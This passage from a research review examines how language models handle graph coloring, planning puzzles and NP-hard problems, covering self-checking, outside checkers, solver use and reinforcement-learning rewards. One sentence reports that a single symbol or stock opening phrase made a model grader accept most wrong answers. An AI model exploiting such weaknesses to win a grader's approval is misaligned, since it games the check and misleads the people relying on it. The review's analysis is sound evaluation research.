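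Their other main argument was that models failed at about the same puzzle size even with the solution algorithm in the prompt. For the Tower of Hanoi, this suggests trouble carrying out the steps, which is a serious weakness but not a failure to find a plan. They reported the same result for Checkers Jumping, in which red and blue checkers on a line have to swap sides. But the algorithm they supplied there just tries every legal move and backs up when stuck. A model following it still has to do the whole search, so that result doesn't separate planning from execution.

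Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To make the output limit less of a constraint, they asked for only a few Tower of Hanoi moves at a time, continuing from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around 8 disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse, struggling from 4 disks on and often moving back and forth endlessly.

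Puzzle size was a poor guide to difficulty in the River Crossing tests, which used only solvable versions. Gemini reliably solved one with 100 pairs and a boat for four, but this requires no search. One pair can ferry the others across, one pair at a time, in 197 crossings, and nobody is ever separated from their own agent. Gemini used the most tokens and failed most often on puzzles with four or five pairs and a boat for three, where the solution is less obvious.

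*LEAD* (2026) examined the errors of two newer models, o4-mini and GPT-5.2, and counted wrong choices of move separately from wrong updates of the position after a move. Most errors were wrong choices in the Tower of Hanoi and wrong updates in Checkers Jumping. The wrong updates typically occurred in long runs of checkers of the same color, which models tend to miscopy. The term "collapse" therefore covered at least two different kinds of failure.

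Splitting the work into small pieces can get around both problems. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system of language models that completed a Tower of Hanoi solution of more than a million moves, about the number 20 disks require, without a mistake. The result applies to the whole system and doesn't show how far one model can get in a single reply.

### A sharp drop from small errors

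Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, studied long, repetitive tasks such as reversing a list, adding large numbers and solving the Tower of Hanoi. They found that the success rate is poorly fitted by the formula p^n, which treats slips in an n-step solution as independent. In their account, a model's attention to the right earlier tokens is always slightly off. These small errors add up over the length of the task, and the output goes wrong only when the total crosses a threshold.

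Their formula has two adjustable numbers, a noise rate r and the number q of directions in which an error can plausibly go. For q = 2 it reduces to

> accuracy = 1 − e^(−1/(r·c²))

where c is the length of the task. The table compares this, for r = 0.0001, with independent slips at a rate of about 0.6% per step, chosen so that both give 50% at 120 steps:

| Steps | Independent slips | Accumulating errors |
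|---|---|---|
| 30 | 84% | 100% |
| 60 | 71% | 94% |
| 120 | 50% | 50% |
| 240 | 25% | 16% |
| 480 | 6% | 4% |

In the last column, accuracy stays almost perfect at first, then drops quickly, although the method and noise rate never change. Raju and Netrapalli tested the full formula on eight tasks with Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, using about 200,000 prompts. It fit well in most cases, deviated systematically in some and failed completely in one. They offer the formula as an alternative to the idea that reasoning collapses.

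A sudden drop is therefore poor evidence that a model lacks an ability. *BeyondBench* (2025) reports that most open models can solve the Tower of Hanoi with 3 to 5 disks but fail completely with 6 or more, and it treats such drops as a sign that models lack proper backtracking. But the sixth disk raises the minimum number of moves from 31 to 63, and the standard solution involves no backtracking.

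### Controls that separate the causes

The most direct way to check for misreading is to have the model restate the graph, for example by listing each node's neighbors, and use a script to compare the list with the prompt. Even if the list is correct, the model can invent edges later in its working, so a tester should also check the final answer against the graph as the model described it. If the answer is wrong for the real graph but right for the model's version, misreading is the likely cause. Heyman and Zylberberg made this comparison for the false "impossible" replies.

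To control for output limits, testers can raise the limit and rerun the unfinished problems. In the second coloring study, 421 of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 6,600 replies on eight-node graphs reached the limit. Heyman and Zylberberg reran those problems with double the limit, and all of them finished. Their count of Claude's errors therefore includes no cut-off replies. A larger limit doesn't help when a model stops early on its own, so testers also need to record how long each reply was and whether it ended with an answer.

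Describing the same graph in less text tests whether length is the problem. If replacing long names with numbers raises the score, the graph wasn't too hard for the model's method. GrAlgoBench found similar scores for edge lists, neighbor lists, tables and numbered nodes, but lower scores for much longer names, so the amount of text probably matters mainly when the differences in length are large.

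Renaming the nodes at random leaves both the graph and the length of its description almost unchanged. If the mistakes follow the labels, as they did with nodes 6 and 7, the structure of the graph isn't causing them. *LEAD* hypothesizes that labels can also help, because numbering each checker or each position on the board would mean a model no longer has to copy long runs of identical symbols.

A tester can also use a task that requires no planning. In *Reasoning Models Reason Well, Until They Don't*, Rameshkumar, Huang and colleagues (2025) asked models for a path between two nodes, a task that takes a number of steps proportional to the size of the graph. They chose it partly because some of Apple's puzzles had exponentially long solutions, which left the results open to the objection about output limits. Some of their graphs were chains of up to 1,536 steps, in which each node leads to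 only one other. On a chain, the model never has to choose between edges or back up. It only has to find the next edge and copy it down. Accuracy still fell sharply on long chains. This can only be a failure to look up edges, copy them or keep going, although Rameshkumar and colleagues describe it as a limit on reasoning.

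## Whether models can check their own answers

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, found that GPT-4 did much worse on coloring problems when it checked its own answers. We would expect a model that reasons to be at least a good checker, even if it is a poor solver, because checking a coloring only requires looking up edges, whereas finding one may require undoing a choice. Such a model could then improve its own work by rejecting bad answers and trying again, and by 2023 several groups had reported that language models can do this.

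### GPT-4 as its own critic

The experiment used 100 random planar graphs (graphs that can be drawn without crossing edges). The prompt gave the smallest number of colors that would work. GPT-4 proposed a coloring, and a separate prompt asked GPT-4 whether it was correct. If GPT-4 said it was correct, the loop ended. Otherwise, its criticism and all the earlier attempts went into the next prompt, for up to 15 rounds. In other runs, a script checked the colorings instead. The runs in the last three rows of the table repeated the original prompt without feedback.

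| Method | Graphs colored correctly, of 100 |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 16 |
| GPT-4 criticizes its own answers | 2 |
| Script says only right or wrong | 38 |
| Script names the first clash | 37 |
| Script names every clash | 34 |
| Up to 15 separate attempts, script picks a correct one | 40 |
| Up to 25 separate attempts, script picks a correct one | 44 |
| 15 separate attempts, most common answer wins | 14 |

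A reliable checker would have approved the 16 correct first answers, so it could not have lowered the score. GPT-4 rejected nearly all of them and replaced them with worse ones. Stechly and colleagues examined every round in the 2023 version of the study, where self-criticism scored 1%. A correct coloring appeared at some point in 40 of the 100 runs, but GPT-4 approved a coloring in only four runs, and all four were wrong.

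More detailed feedback from the script didn't help either. When the script reported a clash between two nodes, GPT-4 gave them different colors 94% of the time, but it changed colors just as often when the script falsely reported a clash between two correctly colored neighbors. A change that fixes one edge can break another, which may be why following the feedback worked no better than starting over.

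The vote in the last row works poorly for graph coloring. Swapping the names of the three colors turns one valid coloring into six, so even correct answers seldom match.

### What GPT-4 got wrong as a checker

Stechly and colleagues also tested checking separately on five colorings of each graph. One was correct, one had a single node recolored to match a neighbor, one had no clashes but too many colors, one was random, and one came from GPT-4. Of the 500 colorings, 118 were correct.

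| | GPT-4 accepted | GPT-4 rejected |
|---|---|---|
| 118 correct colorings | 5 | 113 |
| 382 wrong colorings | 25 | 357 |

GPT-4 judged 362 of the 500 colorings correctly (72.4%), accepting 5 correct ones and rejecting 357 wrong ones. Rejecting every coloring would have scored higher, at 382 of 500 (76.4%). GPT-4's approval was also no evidence that a coloring was correct, since it accepted 4% of the correct colorings and 7% of the wrong ones.

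Even the 72.4% score overstates how well GPT-4 checks colorings. A hundred of the incorrect colorings gave no two adjacent vertices the same color and were wrong only because they used too many colors. GPT-4 gave that reason for about ten of them. It usually rejected the others by wrongly claiming that two adjacent vertices shared a color, and these rejections still counted as correct.

GPT-4's most common mistake when checking colorings was to claim an edge between two nodes that had the same color but were not connected. One such mistake is enough to reject a correct coloring. If 14 nodes are split into color groups of 5, 5 and 4, there are 26 pairs of nodes with the same color. A checker that misjudged one in ten of these pairs, independently, would reject 94% of correct colorings, close to the 96% that GPT-4 rejected.

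The prompt made the task harder than necessary by requiring GPT-4 to answer a correct coloring with only a fixed phrase, so GPT-4 had to reach a verdict before writing out any comparisons. A later prompt, in *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (2025), asks for step-by-step checking before the verdict. When Stechly and colleagues let GPT-4 reason first, it rejected 71 of the 118 correct colorings, down from 113, but accepted 41 wrong ones, up from 25. Its accuracy rose to 77.6%, about one percentage point above the accuracy of rejecting every coloring.

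With this improved checker, the full loop scored 0%, which is hard to explain. If GPT-4 had recognized 40% of its 16 correct first answers, the loop would have kept about six. Either GPT-4 checked answers less accurately inside the loop than on the prepared colorings, or another part of the loop failed.

### Why 15 attempts solved only 40%

If every attempt on every graph had an independent 16% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in 15 attempts would be

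> 1 − 0.84^15 ≈ 0.93

So GPT-4 should have solved about 93 of the 100 graphs, but it solved 40. This is probably because it colored some graphs fairly often and the rest almost never, so further attempts on the rest added little.

In the 2023 version, however, the single attempt used temperature 0, which makes the output nearly the same every time, while the 15 attempts used temperature 1, which makes it more varied. The success rate per attempt may therefore have been lower than 16%. If it were about 3.3% on every graph, we would expect 40 successes with 15 attempts per graph and about 57 with 25, but GPT-4 had only 44 with 25. The successes still look concentrated on certain graphs, though less so than the first calculation suggests.

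This also limits an outside checker, which can pick out a correct coloring only if the model produces one. On more than half of these graphs, GPT-4 didn't produce one in 25 attempts.

### Checking by reasoning models

*Planning in Strawberry Fields* (Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues, 2024) tested OpenAI's first reasoning models on graph coloring problems. o1-mini (September 2024) solved 96% of 220 problems generated with the GPT-4 study's code. The team then generated 50 harder graphs with 20 nodes and around 60 edges, which, unlike the earlier ones, did not have to be planar. On these, o1-mini solved 50% and o1-preview solved 64%.

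Another of their tests gives more evidence about checking than these solving scores do. They changed 100 small block-stacking problems so that no plan could reach the goal. o1-preview correctly called 27 of them unsolvable, but it wrote a full plan for 54. Following any of those plans step by step would show that it breaks a rule or misses the goal, so o1-preview either didn't check them or checked them badly.

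OpenAI hid o1's chain of thought, so outsiders couldn't see how often it checked its work, but they can read the reasoning of open models. *Exposing Weaknesses of Large Reasoning Models through Graph Algorithm Problems*, the GrAlgoBench paper, examines the reasoning of QwQ-32B, Qwen3-32B and another 32B model. Each response was split at words such as "wait", "but" and "so". Qwen2.5-72B then labeled each piece as a check of earlier work, a change of strategy or something else. A check counted as effective if it correctly identified an earlier error.

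Checks made up a substantial part of the responses, but in most cases fewer than 30% of them were effective. The models seldom wrote much more after finding the answer. For QwQ-32B, on average at least 88% of the text came before or at the first correct answer. The GrAlgoBench paper therefore attributes most of the models' "overthinking" (text that uses tokens without improving the answer) to frequent, ineffective checking.

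This measure counts a check as effective only if it finds an error, so even a perfect checker would score low if most steps were correct. Suppose a model checks 100 steps, 20 of which contain an error, and finds all 20. Only 20% of its checks count as effective, because the other 80 confirm correct steps. The measure also leaves out the errors a model missed, which we would need to know to judge how well it checks. The finding is decent evidence that these models use many tokens per error found, but weak evidence that they can't tell correct steps from incorrect ones.

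### Whether the GPT-4 result still holds

Nobody seems to have repeated the coloring check with a leading model from 2026. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) tests how well 21 open models check solutions to problems including 3-SAT and Sudoku, but not graph coloring.

The closest recent figures come from logic programming. In *LLMs as ASP Programmers* (2026), models wrote programs in a logic language and revised them until the output passed a check. The table gives the share of approved outputs that were wrong, over 1,000 problems:

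| Model | Approved outputs that were wrong |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 5.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.8% |
| o4-mini | 12.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (May 2025) | 13.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37.3% |

The same figure for GPT-4's colorings was 25 out of 30, or 83%. The comparison is loose because the figure also depends on how many candidates were right to begin with. Revision also raised average accuracy here, from 54.6% to 78.0%, whereas GPT-4's self-criticism had lowered it. But a solver runs programs of this kind, so the models weren't relying only on their own reading.

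I expect the best current models to check small colorings well. Even in early 2025, o3-mini made almost no errors on Heyman and Zylberberg's eight-node graphs, which would be hard for a model that routinely found clashes where there were none. I would not generalize GPT-4's 96% rejection rate to other models.

*Discover and Prove* (2026), which describes a theorem-proving system, found that self-checking reduced minor computational errors in algebra and number theory from nine to four. It did little for combinatorics problems that the model had misunderstood or to which it had added conditions, since a check based on the same misreading will tend to confirm the original answer.

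The direction of the errors also varies. Models that mark mathematics answers tend to accept too many wrong ones. Gupta and Joshi cite one that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. Some are easy to fool. A single symbol or a stock opening phrase raised Llama 3 70B's average false acceptance rate to 80.6%. So we can't correct for poor checking by assuming that a model is always too strict or always too lenient.

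### What poor checking shows about reasoning

Stechly and colleagues connect the coloring result to the view that models retrieve approximate answers. They argue that an algorithm can check an answer more easily than it can find one, but that there is no reason to expect the same of a system that retrieves answers. On this view, GPT-4's failure at checking, the easier task, would count against the idea that it reasons.

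Their other tasks complicate this argument. One was the Game of 24, in which the player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. The others were Blocksworld, the block-stacking problem, and its disguised version with misleading names. These are the percentages solved when GPT-4 made one attempt, when it checked its own answers with the original prompt or step by step, and when an outside checker named the first error:

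| Task | One attempt | Own check, original prompt | Own check, step by step | Outside checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5 | 3 | 32 | 38 |
| Coloring | 16 | 2 | 0 | 37 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 53 | 87 |
| Disguised Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 5 | 6 |

In the Game of 24, GPT-4 found an answer only 5% of the time but, working step by step, judged 98.8% of proposed answers correctly. We would expect a reasoner to be better at checking answers than finding them, and this gap made self-criticism nearly as useful as an outside checker. GPT-4 has less to misread in an expression with four numbers than in a coloring, where it must keep track of two dozen edges. So its failure on coloring looks more like unreliable reading than a general inability to check.

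The retrieval view has better support in Blocksworld. GPT-4 wrongly rejected 15% of the correct plans when the actions had ordinary names and 97% when they had misleading ones, so its checking depended heavily on familiar words.

A model can also be poor at checking answers but good at solving problems. A solver that follows a sound procedure produces valid colorings without a final check. Greedy coloring, for example, never gives two neighboring vertices the same color. A low checking score therefore doesn't show that a model is bad at solving, and testers need to measure solving separately.

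### Pairing a model with an outside checker

If a model can suggest good answers but can't reliably recognize them, one remedy is to let a program do the recognizing. Kambhampati and colleagues call their general design for this LLM-Modulo:

1. The model reads the problem and suggests an answer.
2. A set of critics tests it. "Hard" critics check correctness, such as a script that goes through the edges of a graph or a program that simulates a plan. "Soft" critics judge matters such as style, and can themselves be language models.
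3. If every hard critic approves, the system returns the answer. Otherwise, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt and the model tries again.

People help write down the rules of the domain and complete vague problem statements, but they don't steer individual attempts. Kambhampati and colleagues want to avoid the Clever Hans effect, named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to its questioner's body language. Similarly, someone who keeps prompting a model until it gives the right answer may be supplying that answer.

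The design guarantees that any answer it returns satisfies the hard critics, however unreliable the model is, but it may not return one. If the model never produces a valid coloring, or none exists, the loop runs until it reaches its limit. An answer that satisfies the critics can still be wrong if the critics' rules contain mistakes.

In the tests by Valmeekam and colleagues, an outside checker raised o1-preview's score on the 50 hard colorings from 64% to 94% within 10 rounds, and o1-mini's from 50% to 84% within 15. With the checker, o1-mini cost $14.18 for the whole set and solved more graphs than o1-preview alone, which cost $26.65. If each attempt had independently had a 50% chance of success on every graph, 15 attempts would have solved nearly all of them, so o1-mini's failures, like GPT-4's, were probably concentrated on certain graphs.

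How much an outside checker helps depends on the plans the model suggests. With one, GPT-4 reached 82% on Blocksworld within 15 rounds but only about 10% on the disguised version, where it seldom suggested a plausible plan.

Detailed feedback may be more useful to a search program than it was to GPT-4. In *CORE* (2026), a checker reports which choices conflict, and a search program uses the reports to choose what to try next. On 200 block problems, the small model Qwen2.5-7B solved 41% directly, 55% when it refined its own answers and 73% with this system. *CORE* also includes a coloring experiment, but it replaces the language model with a simulated source of guesses, so it tests only the search program.

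## Solvers, code and training on generated problems

If a model is allowed to write and run code, it can use a solver for the whole search. A correct graph coloring is then weak evidence that the model could have found one in its own chain of thought. Training also changes what a score means, because developers can train models with the same generators and checkers that testers use.

### Coloring as an integer program

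Solvers such as Gurobi take integer programs, which consist of whole-number variables, linear conditions on them, and a total to minimize or maximize. For coloring, let x[A,1] be 1 if node A has color 1 and 0 otherwise, and let y[1] be 1 if any node has color 1. Five nodes never need more than five colors, so the program for the pentagon with the diagonal AC is:

```
minimize    y[1] + y[2] + y[3] + y[4] + y[5]
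such that   x[v,1] + x[v,2] + ... + x[v,5] = 1    for each node v
            x[u,c] + x[v,c] ≤ y[c]                for each edge (u,v) and color c
            every x and y is 0 or 1
```

The first condition gives each node exactly one color. For edge AB and color 1, the second becomes x[A,1] + x[B,1] ≤ y[1]. So A and B can't both have color 1, and if either has it, color 1 counts as used. There are 30 variables and 35 conditions in all. The coloring A1, B2, C3, D1, E2 meets every condition with a total of 3 colors.

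To prove that no smaller total is possible, a solver first solves an easier version of the problem in which the variables may be fractions. Making every node half color 1 and half color 2 meets all the conditions with a total of 2, so this version only proves that at least two colors are needed. The solver can then add a condition for the triangle, x[A,c] + x[B,c] + x[C,c] ≤ y[c], for each color c. The left sides for the five colors add up to 3, because A, B and C have one color each, so the total must be at least 3.

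A model that writes this program only has to know the standard formulation, copy the six edges correctly and read the colors off the solver's output.

### EHOP with a solver

Duchnowski and colleagues tested this on their EHOP problems. They asked models to write Python code that calls Gurobi, ran the code, and had the model turn the output back into an answer. Code that crashed counted as a failure. The table gives the percentage of the random instances solved optimally, with the "everyday" column averaging three wordings:

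| Problem | Model | Textbook, no solver | Textbook, solver | Everyday, solver | Inverted textbook, solver |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coloring | GPT-4o | 60.7 | 56.0 | 12.2 | 14.7 |
| Coloring | R1 | 100.0 | 91.3 | 97.1 | 51.3 |
| Knapsack | GPT-4o | 48.0 | 89.3 | 81.8 | 88.7 |
| Knapsack | R1 | 62.7 | 98.0 | 99.3 | 98.7 |
| Traveling salesman | GPT-4o | 31.3 | 86.0 | 48.9 | 75.3 |
| Traveling salesman | R1 | 34.7 | 82.0 | 76.4 | 71.3 |

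The solver more than doubled both models' scores on the textbook traveling salesman problems, and with it their scores barely depended on how difficult the instances were. On the set where the greedy rule fails, GPT-4o solved 87.3% of the traveling salesman problems with the solver and 24.7% without it.

Rewording hurt GPT-4o more with the solver than without. Everyday wording lowered its coloring score by 6.5 points when it worked in text and by 43.8 points when it wrote code. Gurobi finds a best coloring of nine nodes almost at once, so the lost points must come from the program GPT-4o wrote or from how it reported the result. More surprisingly, GPT-4o with the solver solved fewer than 5% of textbook coloring problems with 12 and 15 nodes. Gurobi solves graphs of that size easily too, so these failures must also come from the program or the reporting.

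Duchnowski and colleagues read 100 attempts in which R1 used the solver and failed. In 41, R1 kept writing after its answer and broke the required format. Another 32 had Python errors, most often an unclosed parenthesis, and 20 had copying errors, such as invented or forgotten edges, so few of the attempts failed because R1 reasoned badly about optimization.

Wang and Roth left even less of the work to the model in *LLMs as Translators, Not Thinkers*. Models such as GPT-4o and o1 only extracted the graph from a story about delivery hubs, which also contained irrelevant facts. A fixed program then searched for the Hamiltonian cycle, so the task tested the models' reading and required almost no planning from them. This method beat both direct reasoning and a search guided by the model. Results also depended on the output format, and were best when models listed each node's neighbors in the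 order the story mentioned them.

### Code on larger graphs

Tang and colleagues prompted two models to write and run code for the GraphArena problems. These are the percentages solved optimally:

| Model | Polynomial, small | Polynomial, large | NP-hard, small | NP-hard, large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, in text | 76.9 | 43.5 | 47.3 | 6.3 |
| GPT-4o, with code | 62.7 | 51.1 | 46.5 | 7.9 |
| DeepSeek-V2, in text | 51.4 | 24.7 | 33.7 | 3.1 |
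| DeepSeek-V2, with code | 60.9 | 38.0 | 31.2 | 3.5 |

Writing code helped both models on large graphs when the task was solvable in polynomial time by a textbook algorithm. It made GPT-4o worse on small graphs, which Tang and colleagues attribute to errors in extracting the graph and writing the code.

Writing code hardly helped on the large NP-hard problems, although exact programs can solve them, which is how Tang and colleagues got the answer key. GPT-4o's programs gave a feasible answer 46.8% of the time, but most of those answers were not optimal. A correct exact program would have returned the optimum, so GPT-4o must often have written a heuristic or given its program the wrong graph. Writing code also raised the share of replies with no usable answer from about 3% to about 18%. EHOP used smaller graphs, and its prompt specified an exact solver, so the model did not have to choose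 a method. These differences probably explain much of the gap between 86% there and 7.9% here.

### Newer models with a limited number of tool calls

*MathConstraint* (2026) gave twelve models a Python environment with general-purpose solvers for logical constraints. A model could run code in up to eight rounds, with at most 60 seconds per run, and could not import the software that generated the problems. These are scores on the harder set:

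| Model | No tools | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 66.9 | 80.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 77.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51.7 | 72.9 |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 18.5 | 70.5 |
| Grok 4.20 | 58.1 | 66.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 39.5 | 41.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 39.5 | 36.5 |

Tools also changed the ranking, moving Claude Opus 4.7 from fifth to second. The paper's headline gain of 28 points is the average for six of the models. For all ten leading models, the average score rose by about 21 points, from 42.0% to 63.5%. On the easier set, tools lowered DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score from 82.7% to 71.8%.

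Sonnet ran without extended thinking and gained the most, 52 points. *MathConstraint* concludes that tools can partly substitute for a long chain of thought, which seems right. But about 60% of Sonnet's code runs and 54% of Opus's were brute-force loops that tried candidates one by one instead of calling a solver. Grok used the Z3 solver in 44% of its runs. "With tools" therefore covers both a model that states the constraints for a solver and one that programs its own search.

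The researchers studied smaller budgets by cutting the recorded runs short and scoring whatever answer remained. Halving the budget from eight rounds to four lowered some models' scores by as much as 37 points. Most successful runs evidently took several rounds of writing, debugging and running code. But the models weren't told of any limit, and one told it had four rounds might have skipped some exploratory steps. As the paper acknowledges, the 37-point drop probably overestimates the effect of a real limit.

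### Are NP-complete problems still informative when models can write code?

Yang and colleagues, who built NPPC, argue that they are. Their argument has a sound basis, because no known program solves every instance of an NP-complete problem quickly. A tester can therefore always generate instances that are too hard for a given solver.

The instances in the prompts are far from that point. NPPC's largest travelling salesman problems have 40 cities, whereas specialists proved a tour of 85,900 points optimal in 2006. Some short problems are hard for solvers, such as random 3-SAT formulas that have several hundred variables and lie near the transition. But all models that gave such a formula to the same solver would fail alike, so their scores would reflect the solver's limits.

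*MathConstraint* reports that, within its harder set, the time the reference solver took on an instance had almost no relation to how often models solved it. The correlation was −0.15 without tools and −0.14 with them, where −1 would mean that slower instances were always harder for models and 0 would mean no relation. At these sizes, a score with tools mostly measures whether a model can state a problem precisely, write working code and copy data without mistakes. Those skills are useful for practical tasks such as planning deliveries, but they are not evidence that the model can search or plan in its own text. A score therefore means little unless the tester reports which tools were available.

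### Training on earlier versions of a benchmark

*NPHardEval* includes an early experiment on whether new questions protect a benchmark against models trained on its earlier versions. The researchers fine-tuned (further trained) three small models on questions and answers from one to five earlier versions, then tested them on new questions at the usual ten difficulty levels and at ten harder ones.

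Fine-tuning helped on the polynomial-time tasks, but mainly at the sizes in the training data. Qwen-14B's weighted accuracy on shortest paths rose from 0.02 to 0.40 at levels 1–10 and fell from 0.14 to 0.11 at levels 11–20. The exception was finding a number's position in a sorted array, where Qwen-14B improved in both ranges.

Fine-tuning seemed to hurt performance on the NP-complete tasks. Mistral 7B scored 0.58 on yes-or-no coloring before fine-tuning and zero after one round, and the other two models also fell to zero. A lack of skill doesn't explain a score of zero on yes-or-no questions, because guessing would get some of them right. More likely, the fine-tuned models no longer answered in a form the script could read, or they always gave the same wrong answer. The result is therefore weak evidence for the researchers' conclusion that NP-complete problems are hard to "hack" with questions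 and answers alone.

GraphArena provides better evidence for the opposite conclusion. Tang and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2-7B on 10,000 additional problems, with the correct paths or sets of nodes as the answers. Its score on small polynomial-time problems rose from 20.4% to 84.3%, slightly above the 82.2% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a far more capable model in general. On small NP-hard problems it rose from 21.5% to 39.5%, and on large ones from 1.5% to 6.2%, about the same as GPT-4o. These scores are a poor guide to how the models compare on other work.

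### Learning or mimicking

The other *NPHardEval* experiment put five worked examples in the prompt, either at the question's difficulty level or up to five levels easier or harder. The researchers reasoned that a model that learns the method from the examples should do equally well whatever their level, since the method is the same, while a model that does well only with examples at the question's own level is merely mimicking them. They tested this on searching an array and finding the fewest edits that turn one string into another, neither of which is a graph problem.

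The proprietary models' scores varied little with the difficulty of the examples, and the researchers concluded that these models were learning. The open models did better with harder examples than with easier ones, which the researchers took as a sign of mimicry.

The test doesn't support either conclusion, because a model that ignored the examples would produce the same pattern of scores. GPT-4 Turbo scored 1.00 on array search without any examples, so adding them couldn't raise its score. On string edits it scored 0.54 without examples and between 0.39 and 0.56 with them.

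Claude 2 improved on array search, from 0.45 to between 0.58 and 0.77. But the share of its replies that the script couldn't read also fell, from 26% to at most 7.5%, so it may only have learned the answer format. With easier examples, the open model Yi-34B instead dropped from 0.62 to 0.14 or less, and 87% to 94% of its replies were unreadable. A test that separates learning a method from learning a format would need a task whose method the models didn't already know, and it would have to count unreadable replies separately.

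### How a checker becomes a reward

Reinforcement learning scores the replies a model writes itself, so unlike fine-tuning on answers, it needs a checker but no example solutions. In GRPO, a common method, the model writes several replies to the same problem. Training then makes the replies with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

Li, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *NP-Engine*, used a reward with two parts. A reply gets 1 point if it follows the required format and −1 if it doesn't. An infeasible solution then gets −1.5, and a feasible one gets its quality, a number up to 1. For a tour, the quality is the length of a reference tour divided by the length of the model's tour. The reference comes from a fast heuristic, so it isn't always optimal. With a reference tour of length 100, three correctly formatted replies would earn:

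| Reply | If every valid tour earned full credit | With credit for quality |
|---|---|---|
| Valid tour of length 125 | 2 | 1.8 |
| Valid tour of length 200 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Tour that misses a city | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Under the full-credit rule, training reinforces both valid tours equally and gives the model no reason to prefer the shorter one.

### What NP-Engine and Forge taught a small model

Li and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on ten NP-hard tasks, including coloring, maximum clique, Hamiltonian cycle and traveling salesman. The share of valid answers on new test problems rose from 29.6% to 93.1%, compared with 62.1% for GPT-4o (August 2024) and 91.5% for o3 (2025). Average quality, with invalid answers counted as zero, rose from 14.6% to 46.6%.

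*Forge* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports the same figures for a model with the same base and training tasks. Most of its authors are also the same, so this is the same result rather than a replication.

Dividing the average quality by the share of valid answers gives the quality of the valid answers alone, and this changes the picture:

| Tasks | Valid before | Valid after | Quality of valid answers before | After | o3 |
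|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clique, independent set, coloring | 11.0% | 89.7% | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.89 |
| Meeting scheduling | 40.0% | 85.0% | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.95 |
| Splitting a graph in half | 67.0% | 99.0% | 0.51 | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Knapsack and similar | 26.7% | 93.7% | 0.57 | 0.84 | 1.00 |
| Traveling salesman, Hamiltonian cycle | 3.5% | 98.2% | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0.88 |

In four of the five groups, training made answers valid far more often but barely improved their quality. A quality of 0.29 corresponds to a tour about three and a half times as long as the reference. GPT-4o's routes were valid only 52% of the time, but their quality was 0.57. The comparison before and after training is imperfect, because the few problems that the untrained model answered validly may have been easier. Still, the model seems to have learned mostly how to obey the rules and little about how to optimize.

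Giving credit for quality improved answers in a *Forge* comparison. A model trained with a yes-or-no reward gave valid answers 86.6% of the time, but their quality was only about 0.21, compared with 0.50 with graded credit. Without graded credit, the training appears to have favored any valid answer, however poor.

*Forge* also fine-tuned the same base model on 10,000 solutions written by a much larger model. The fine-tuned model gave valid answers only 56.8% of the time, though with a quality of about 0.76. Its average score on five unrelated benchmarks, covering logic, mathematics, science and following instructions, fell from 50.4 to 38.4. Reinforcement learning raised that average to 53.6.

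Li and colleagues' control, the same base model trained only on mathematics problems, reached 53.9, so this rise doesn't depend on optimization problems. That casts doubt on their view that it comes from an "optimization mindset" that transfers to other work. Practice at reasoning before answering and at following a format could account for it. They also credit the variety of training tasks, but the average was 53.0 with three tasks and 53.6 with all ten.

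### Credit for single steps

A reward at the end doesn't tell a model which step went wrong. On the five-node graph, for example, starting a Hamiltonian path with A-C is a mistake that shows only later. Astorga, Seedat and van der Schaar (2026), in *Optimization-like Reasoning in LLMs over Expanding Search Spaces*, used a solver to give credit at every step. If V is the best result still reachable, the reward for a step is

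> V after the step − V before the step

A step earns 0 if the best result is still reachable after it, and a mistake immediately earns a negative reward. The researchers call this family of tasks OPT★ and illustrate it with the traveling salesman problem, but they trained models on other tasks, such as the knapsack problem and assigning people to roles.

Qwen2.5-3B built complete solutions without help before and after training with each kind of reward. On knapsack, it found the optimum 0.8% of the time before training, 2.0% after training with a reward at the end, and 10.5% after training with step-by-step credit that also ranked competing steps. On role assignment, the figures were 1.2%, 9.0% and 9.3%, so step-by-step credit was barely better than a reward at the end.

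Training on role assignment also raised scores at all four levels of difficulty on two tasks the models hadn't been trained on, job scheduling and a version of satisfiability. Training on mathematics or code barely changed those scores. These results are better evidence of a shared optimization skill than those in *Forge*, but the training sets differed in size, and the models continued partial solutions from a solver instead of starting from scratch. Astorga and colleagues also report that training on role assignment and satisfiability improved two 3B models' scores on mathematics competitions.

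### What fresh instances can't rule out

*Forge* describes its benchmark as free of contamination because a program generates every instance. The model therefore can't recall the answers, but it may still use a procedure it learned from the same program, since the researchers trained it on that program's output. The test problems came from the same generators at larger sizes, such as 45 to 55 cities after training on up to 45.

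A model that learns a procedure for coloring new graphs well has gained a real ability. But its score doesn't measure planning in general, and it isn't directly comparable with the score of a model that never trained on coloring problems. Outsiders usually don't know which proprietary models have had this training, so they need tests that a narrow procedure would fail.

The easiest such test uses bigger graphs. In one OPT★ experiment, Qwen2.5-7B had to cover target squares with puzzle pieces and got eight tries at each puzzle. After training only on the easiest level, it solved 32.4% of the puzzles at that level but 2.5% at the hardest. After training on all four levels, it solved 10.0% at the easiest and 5.2% at the hardest. Ordinary slips also become more common as the work gets longer, so a falling score doesn't prove that the procedure was narrow.

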